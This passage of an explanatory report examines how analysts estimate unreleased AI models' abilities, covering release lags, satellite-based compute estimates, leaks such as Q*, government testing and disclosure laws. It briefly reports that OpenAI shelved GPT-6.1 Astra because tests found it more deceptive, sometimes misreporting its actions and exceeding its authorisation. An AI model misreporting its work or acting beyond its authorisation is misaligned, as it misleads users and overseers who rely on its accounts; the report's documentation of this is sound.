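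The public learned of OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model through its results. OpenAI announced the model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in October published 722 of its manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians can check the proofs, but to calculate a success rate they would also need to know how many problems the model attempted.

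OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to *The New York Times*.

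The 50-day minimum assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the model it replaced, which is likely but unproven. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model is its most capable for complex professional projects, but that claim compares it with products that customers can buy.

Averaging these lags would not give a reliable typical lag. The table includes only models that developers chose to talk about, and its dates mark different events, from the end of training to a public warning.

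### Correcting a trend for the lag

If an analyst has an estimate of the lag, a short calculation shows how far ahead the internal models would be. Let I(t) be the level of ability inside the developer in month t, measured on a scale that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon. With a doubling time of D months:

I(t) = I(0) × 2^(t/D)

If every model waits L months for release, the public level P(t) is the internal level of L months earlier:

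P(t) = I(t − L) = I(0) × 2^((t − L)/D)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the gap:

I(t) / P(t) = 2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of four months, a lag of four months puts the internal level at twice the public one, and GPT-4's lag of seven months would put it at about 3.4 times. If the best public model had a time horizon of 16 hours, the corrected figures would be 32 and 54 hours. Estimates of the doubling time differ, which matters more as the lag gets longer:

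| Lag | Gap if ability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 5 times | 3.4 times | 2 times |

On a scale that rises in a straight line, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the analyst adjusts for the lag by adding points instead of multiplying. At 15 points a year, the analyst would add five points for a four-month lag and about nine for a seven-month lag.

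A constant lag leaves the slope of the public trend unchanged, but a lengthening lag flattens it. Suppose a model finished one year later than another also waits three months longer. The lag then grows by g = 3/12, or 0.25 months for each month of development. Two models finished D months apart come out further apart than that:

apparent doubling time = (1 + g) × D = 1.25 × 4 = 5 months

For example, a hypothetical developer finishes a model with a one-hour time horizon in January 2025 and releases it three months later, in April. In January 2026 it finishes a model with an eight-hour horizon and releases it six months later, in July. The horizon doubles three times in 12 months inside the company, or once every four months, but the public sees those doublings over 15 months, or once every five months. At that internal rate, the company's horizon reaches almost 23 hours by July 2026, 2.8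 times the public one. An analyst who knew about the six-month lag but used the public doubling time of five months would estimate a gap of only 2.3 times.

The example measures the lag's growth against the dates on which models are finished. If the lag instead grew by three months per year of release dates, the apparent doubling time would be D / (1 − g), or 5.3 months.

Shrinking lags make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the lag fell from GPT-4's seven months to two months for a model finished three and a half years later. The two release dates would be about 12% closer together than the completion dates, so a public doubling time of four months would mean a true one of about four and a half. The two-month figure is a guess, but the example shows that part of the apparent acceleration since GPT-4 could come from faster releases.

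The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **Progress continues during the lag.** OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026, according to Bloomberg. The formula turns a lag of 50 days into a gap of about 1.3 times, which would be too high if the developer made little progress in those weeks.
- **The released model is as capable as the one that the developer finished.** Extra training before release may improve it, and changes that make it safer or cheaper to run may weaken it.
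- **Internal models improve smoothly.** In practice a developer finishes a new model every few months. The gap may be almost nothing on the day of a release and jump when the next training run ends.
- **One lag describes the whole frontier.** Each developer has its own, and the best public model may come from a company that is behind internally but releases sooner.

### How far ahead could internal models be?

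Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, expects the gap to become large. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will first use the most advanced future systems internally. Apollo also warns in *All Governances Papers*, a summary of its work, that such systems may exist "maybe exclusively" behind closed doors.

Developers arguably have an incentive to withhold a model that can do AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, and the model is worth more to its developer than to most customers. Keeping it speeds up the developer's own research while rivals and regulators learn nothing. Each better model then helps build the next one sooner. If this feedback is strong, the lag correction underestimates the gap, because the internal doubling time shrinks while the public one stays the same.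 After an eight-month lag, the gap would be four times at a doubling time of four months and 16 times at two months.

Developers use their best models internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment. The later card also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's "first externally released model" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, in a passage that Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes. This wording would also fit if an unreleased model had reached the threshold earlier, though it may just be careful drafting. The evidence about Anthropic is stronger, since Rodriguez counted three internal models there that were better than any public one.

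The argument for a short lag also starts with developers' incentives. Training is so expensive that developers need revenue and new investment, and customers can switch to whichever company offers the best model. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had taken less than two months to replace the model it shelved.

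OpenAI also lists other releases that autumn: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. These show commercial pressure, but they don't prove a short lag, because a developer that releases a model every month may still have held each one for half a year. A developer can also sell a weaker model while withholding its best one. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it marketed as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price, in the same week that it shelved the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra, which stayed inside the company.

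A delayed release can reflect a developer's difficulties rather than a hidden lead. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines while the company was losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding. An analyst who read the delays as signs of a secret breakthrough would have overestimated Google's position.

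Much of the disagreement is about how close the leader's rivals are and how soon they release their models. Suppose the leading developer keeps everything secret, and a rival three months behind releases each model after one month. The public then gets each level of ability at most four months after the leader reaches it. If ability doubles every four months, the leader's ability can be at most twice that of the best public model. If the rival instead waits a year to release each model, the maximum lag rises to 15 months and the maximum gap to a factor of more than 13.

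Zvi reports that the leading public models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are currently nearly tied on Epoch AI's index. That favours a short lag in public evidence if the companies' internal models are equally close, which the index can't show.

Evidence from 2026 makes a gap of one to a few months more plausible for general-purpose models than a gap of years. At a doubling time of four months, this would put internal models at 1.2 to two times the public level. The upper end is uncertain because nearly all the known lags are minimums. Apollo's forecast is about more capable systems than today's, so short lags now do not refute it. Developers have a limited number of chips, which they can use to serve customers or to run their own models on research. As models get better at research, the second use becomes more valuable, and the pressure to release may weaken.

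Safety concerns could also lengthen the lag for all developers at once. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for slower AI development. If developers slowed training, internal and public progress would both slow, but if they only postponed releases, internal progress could continue at full speed while the public trend flattened. METR's chart of released models might look the same in both cases, so an analyst would need other evidence to tell them apart.

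## Inferring unpublished progress from indirect evidence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, so he knew how active the field had been. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. In 1943 the army recalled him from the front.

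Flerov was right. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the physicist Igor Golovin remarked that the complete absence of an American response to Flerov's own discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

But Stalin also had intelligence reports. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after June 1941, before Flerov's letter. According to an archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, both the scientists and the intelligence reports led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Nobody knows whether Flerov's inference would have been enough without the spies. His success is also a selective example, because wrong conclusions drawn from gaps in a journal are mostly forgotten.

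### When missing papers are evidence

Bayes' rule applies to a gap in the literature just as it does to a signpost:

odds after = odds before × P(silence | secret programme) / P(silence | no secret programme)

Suppose Flerov initially put the probability of a secret programme at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If there was a programme, silence was very likely, say 90%. If there was none, silence was very unlikely, say 5%, because the field had produced dozens of papers in 1939. Silence was then 18 times as likely with a programme as without one, which raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. But the war could also explain the silence, because many physicists had left their usual research for radar and other military work. If that raises the 5% to 30%, silence is only 3 times as likely with a programme, and the probability of one falls to 43%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the conclusion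 depends mostly on how likely silence would be if nothing were hidden.

AI developers often publish nothing on a subject whether or not they have made a breakthrough, so their silence is weak evidence of one. Google DeepMind has held back papers for commercial reasons, and its competitors publish little about how they train their models. If the chance of silence is 95% for a developer with a breakthrough and 80% for one without, then silence raises an estimated 20% chance of a breakthrough only to about 23%.

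A change in one developer's habits is better evidence. Suppose a laboratory has published on a certain training method every few months for years, then stops while it continues to publish on everything else. If a laboratory would stop like this 60% of the time after a breakthrough and 15% of the time otherwise, the same 20% suspicion rises to 50%. An analyst would still not know what the laboratory had achieved, if anything. Flerov knew enough physics to guess what the missing papers were about, but a team that stops writing about a training method may have succeeded, given up or left for a rival.

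### From cooling equipment to chips

AI developers can withhold papers more easily than they can hide buildings. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its analysts find most sites through news, social media or other databases. They confirm that a building is an AI data centre by looking for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

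Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment gives a measure of power. The analysts count the units and the fans on each one, measure the fans, and look up how much heat similar products can remove. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Estimating IT power, the power available to computers, from cooling capacity requires an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

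Permits also help with the future, since companies need permission for diesel generators before they install them. The next formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover each server's other parts and the equipment that connects the servers. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

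Epoch AI reports that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its specifications for cooling products would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious external fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes it hard for others to repeat the work.

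### A ceiling for Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW from mid-June 2026. Calculating training compute from that figure requires four more numbers.

Power per chip comes from the S-1, the document that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. It lists about 440,000 Nvidia processors and 830 MW, which Epoch AI takes to be the power of the servers. That is 1.89 kilowatts per chip, or 2.15 with the institute's 14% allowance for other IT equipment:

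number of chips = 946,000 kW / 2.15 kW = 440,000

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the site's peak speed is 2.2 × 10²¹. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, using 16-bit arithmetic, and 40% is a reasonable assumption here. For the length of a run, Epoch AI used 90 to 165 days when it estimated the cost of one of OpenAI's models. The two ends give:

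90 days: 2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

165 days: 2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 14.3 million seconds = 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP

If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4, and utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the full range is 3.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The top is about six times the bottom, but reaching either end would require all the errors to be in the same direction. The power figure for this site is probably better than usual because of the S-1. However, inferring the chips from the power is partly circular, because the 946 MW estimate itself comes from the chips and power in that filing. The cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW, is the independent check.

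These figures are an upper limit because they assume that one training run uses the whole site. In practice, SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If one user has a third of the site and gives half of that to a single run, the estimate drops to between 1 and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By comparison, the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for some of the largest models of 2026.

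A ceiling of this kind can rule out some training runs. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW around mid-June 2026, so a 90-day run using all of that capacity could not have finished before mid-September, and no model released that summer can have come from one. Satellite images can also show that a company's claim is exaggerated. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. The site came close to one gigawatt five months later.

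However, the ceiling applies to one site, and a developer can spread a run over several. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is in sites too small or obscure for anyone to have reported them.

### GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

Even a perfect estimate of training compute can give the wrong idea of a model's ability. Until GPT-5, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published the training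 compute of either model.

A change in training method explains this. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then train it to give better answers (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training, by having models reason through problems and rewarding good results. Epoch AI estimates that this let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match one that would have cost $200 million and $2 million. The more expensive model would use about nine times as much compute in total, so anyone judging capability by compute would wrongly rate it higher.

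Satellite images could not have shown that improvement. OpenAI's data centres would also have suggested that the final training run had grown, when it had shrunk. The company's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but much of that paid for experiments. Compute estimates for data centres are therefore better evidence of how much research a developer can do than of how large its next model will be.

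Analysts can also end up reasoning in a circle. Epoch AI derived its compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores, and labels it low-precision. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but the estimate can't then serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

### Job advertisements, staff moves, patents and test entries

Job advertisements can reveal a developer's plans before the work begins, because the developer has to describe the work to recruit people for it. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI advertised for robotics hardware engineers, three and a half years after confirming that it had closed its robotics team. But an advertisement is only evidence of a plan. The company may be building up a list of candidates, or it may drop the project a month later.

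Staff moves are more informative when the person is a specialist. If five experts in chip design join a developer within a few months, the developer is probably designing a chip. Departures are more ambiguous. People leave because a project failed, because it succeeded and they can now raise money on their reputation, or because a rival offered more.

Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which is too late to help much with tracking unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training.

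Anonymous test entries appear much closer to a model's release. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In late April 2024, an unknown model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and users impressed by it speculated that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Two similarly named models followed. On 13 May, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that a version had been on the site. Attentive users had about two weeks' notice of a new OpenAI model and a chance to test it, although many guessed wrongly which model it was. Developers have little reason to enter models they plan to use only internally.

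### Company accounts and chip shipments

Investors and tax authorities require figures that developers would not otherwise publish. SpaceX, which supplies computing to Anthropic, disclosed in its S-1 that Anthropic had committed to pay nearly $45 billion over three years, or about $1.25 billion a month, according to Techopedia. Anthropic confirmed the figures.

This amount can be converted very roughly into chips. For an earlier OpenAI training run, Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At those prices, $1.25 billion a month would rent between 570,000 and 1.14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic took over all of that older site, about 276,000 H100-equivalents, in May 2026. If the contract covers both sites and the old prices still apply, Anthropic would also be renting between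 a quarter and three-quarters of Colossus 2's capacity. This range is wide, but satellite images alone gave no range for Anthropic's share because they don't show who is using the chips.

Accounts are less helpful when a developer is part of a larger company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's capacity is easier to estimate because it disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

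Chip shipments give some advance notice of how much compute AI developers will have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google. Their combined compute was equal to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's. Chips take about three months to go from sale to use, so much of that capacity would come into service around the end of the year. Shipment data don't show whether developers will use it to train one large model, run thousands of small experiments or serve more customers.

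### From Q* to o1

Leaks are the only evidence discussed here that can directly describe an unreleased model's abilities, but they are also the easiest to misread. The reports about OpenAI's "Q*" are a good case study because the company later released a model that readers could compare with them.

Some of the evidence was public before any leak. In May 2023 OpenAI published "Let's Verify Step by Step", a paper about training a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. That July Noam Brown, whose programs had beaten professional poker players, announced that he was joining the company. He wrote that he wanted to generalize the planning methods behind such programs, and that spending a thousand times more on computing an answer might be worthwhile for something like a new cancer drug. A careful reader could have concluded that OpenAI was working on models that spend longer reasoning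 about hard problems, though there was no public evidence yet of how well this worked.

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had sent the board a letter about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some at the company reportedly thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims. The Information also reported on Q*, while The Verge quoted a source who denied the board had received such a letter. A week later Altman declined to discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak". His wording made it very likely that the project was real.

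Q* could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren, a modest ability given that GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a well-known set of such problems. The interest must have been in how Q* had learned to solve them or how its results improved with more compute, but the reports explained neither. A careful reader in November 2023 could therefore have believed that OpenAI had a promising project on mathematical reasoning, but had no good evidence of a threat to humanity. Readers also had to ignore an anonymous document, supposedly from inside OpenAI, which claimed that the company's AI had broken a widely used form of encryption, a claim for which no evidence has emerged.

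The next major report, published by Reuters in July 2024, was much more specific. It described a project called "Strawberry", formerly known as Q*, based on an internal document and people familiar with the work. The project used a special form of post-training and was meant to let models plan ahead and do research on the internet. One source said that OpenAI had tested a model that scored above 90% on MATH, the set of contest problems on which forecasters had so underestimated progress, though Reuters could not establish that this model was Strawberry. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best released model, scored about 77%. By then a reader could reasonably have expected a much better reasoning model within a year. In late August The Information reported that a launch might come that autumn.

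On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI, the full version scored 94.8% on MATH and solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical Olympiad team, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The July report had been right about post-training and probably about the score. The internet research it described came later, in a separate product that OpenAI released in February 2025.

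The nearly ten months between the first Q* reports and o1's preview were not all release lag. If the reports were accurate, the November 2023 system could do school arithmetic problems, and OpenAI spent much of that time making it far more capable.

Another rumour about OpenAI that year concerned GPT-5, which, according to Epoch AI, many people expected as early as November 2023. OpenAI released it 21 months later, in August 2025. Readers had a reason to doubt the rumour, because Altman had said publicly in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A person who believed both stories in November 2023 would have been right only about Q*, so the Q* case alone makes rumours look more reliable than the two cases do together.

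The best use of a leak is to check its details against other evidence. After a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder leaked, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared the transcript's technical claims with public papers, company disclosures and supply-chain data.

### The same traces in the United States and China

Satellite images of Chinese sites are just as sharp, but analysts have fewer documents to go with them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. The analysts judged which buildings were running by looking for coloured streaks left by moving fan blades, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars. A local government notice helped them date another building. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the analysts also compared the cooling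 capacity of four buildings (286 MW) with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

The method of estimating computing capacity from power matters more for Chinese sites. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 476 per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has 1,175 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used American chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

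The computing capacity of sites inside China is also not an upper limit for Chinese developers, because they can use chips elsewhere. According to Fortune (2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models in data centres there and bring the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Other chips may enter China illegally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Other trade figures are ambiguous. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose by 366% in a year, but Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the machines could be for Malaysian data centres or on their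 way to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and says its count almost certainly understates the total.

Estimates of China's total AI computing capacity vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague of the writer independently counted chips and got 2.7 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first figure assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The article's range for that share, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate of 4.6 million from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which includes foreign cloud services.

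A bottleneck in the supply chain can give a firmer limit on chip output than a count. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would therefore be far below Nvidia's even if the estimate of smuggling is badly wrong.

Some Chinese developers are more open than American ones in other respects. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, whereas Epoch AI had to take Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports. Leading Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test them without permission. Analysts know the American developers' buildings fairly well but their best models poorly. They can study many of the Chinese models, but they don't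 know how much compute the companies have or which country it is in.

Compute has been a poor guide to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1 and the lag of the best Chinese models at about six and a half months. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold gap would correspond to about 21 months. The institute names distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, as one of the key factors that have let China narrow the gap. A Chinese developer could not use distillation to catch up with an American model kept inside the company that built it, because it would not have access to that model's answers.

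## What reporting duties and direct access add

Analysts can estimate a developer's compute by counting cooling units, but they can't test its unreleased models. A few government offices can, and some laws now require developers to report on models they only use internally. Comparing open sources with this non-public information shows how much open sources miss. For example, if officials with access learn something in February and everyone else learns it in May, open sources are three months behind on that point.

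### What government testers receive

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Developers give it access through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this access sometimes comes before public release or with different safeguards from the public version. The institute often can't train a model further, which is one reason it thinks its results may understate what models can do.

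The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. These versions allow a better test of ability than the public ones, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping.

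All this access is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme that lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out compulsory approval. The White House finished the scheme in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the text.

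The two offices have moved in opposite directions on publication. Until December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published a long report that combined results from more than 30 models. The report did not name the models or describe how the institute runs its most sensitive tests. The institute has since published some results for named models. The American centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, and Congress began asking why in August. The centre, renamed CAISSI that autumn, still helps with some public work, such as a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI published and used to test about 30 models, according to FedScoop's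 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Testers can also lose access, and a tester who misses the strongest model may wrongly conclude that progress has plateaued. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Less than three weeks later the Trump administration reportedly withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

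### From eight months to 4.7

Hacking is the best case for comparing inside and outside knowledge, because the UK institute has published and revised its estimates. Using METR's method, the institute reported in its trends report that the 50% time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at about eight months and called this an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. It also warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

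The institute may have underestimated growth, partly because of how it dated its results. It plotted each model by its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it had tested later, improved versions. This makes the early models look better than they were at release, which makes the trend look too flat.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated internally that task length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it published the figure that May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate task length grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. The new estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one gives between 4.1 and 5 months.

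However, progress did not necessarily speed up between November and February. The first estimate seems to include models going back to early 2023, while the second starts with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. METR's doubling time also depends heavily on the starting date, and the same effect probably explains part of the institute's revision.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, would complete 80% of hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By a rough calculation, if that task length doubled every eight months, it would have reached about 28 minutes by April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or longer on every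 attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six.

Nobody can tell from these results how far above the trend the two models are, because the longest task takes only 12 hours. The institute also limits how much text a model may process per task, to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text). Without this limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Direct access to a model doesn't let evaluators measure abilities beyond what their hardest tests cover.

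Access did reveal an improvement that a chart of releases would not show, because Mythos Preview kept the same name and outsiders had no new release to plot. The institute also runs "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into over many steps. No model had completed a range called Cooling Tower until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. That version also completed another range, of 32 steps, in six of ten attempts.

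### Would public evidence have shown the same change?

Public data was mostly enough to detect the faster trend since late 2024. METR's doubling times for software tasks, 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, were public in January 2026, a month before the institute's internal estimate. An outsider who assumed that AI improves at hacking about as fast as at programming could have reached roughly the institute's conclusion at the same time. The institute later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on recent models and noted that this was close to its own figure.

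That assumption needed checking, but outsiders had little data to check it with. Developers' published scores on the Cybench security contests had beaten forecasts, but percentage scores close to the maximum can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The public had to wait about three months for the institute's figure. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows by more than half over that period.

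Outsiders could test GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke the trend, once OpenAI released it. Anthropic gave the other, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so most outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic and those organisations chose to publish. The institute probably helped mainly by independently confirming Mythos Preview's capabilities, rather than by revealing them earlier, since Anthropic had its own reasons for describing the model as powerful.

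### Laws that reach internal models

Government testers see the models that developers submit, and disclosure laws could in principle cover the rest. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows it closely. The EU's AI Act is broader, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply with its safety duties.

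| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious safety incidents | Notice of models above 10²⁵ FLOP; risk reports on models for the EU market; serious incidents | Much the same as in California |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
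| When | Summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule; incidents within 15 days | Notice within two weeks; risk report by the time of launch | Summaries as in California; incidents within 72 hours |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and reports on released models, but not the summaries | Summaries of risk reports where these help to reduce risk | Safety frameworks and reports on released models |
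| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

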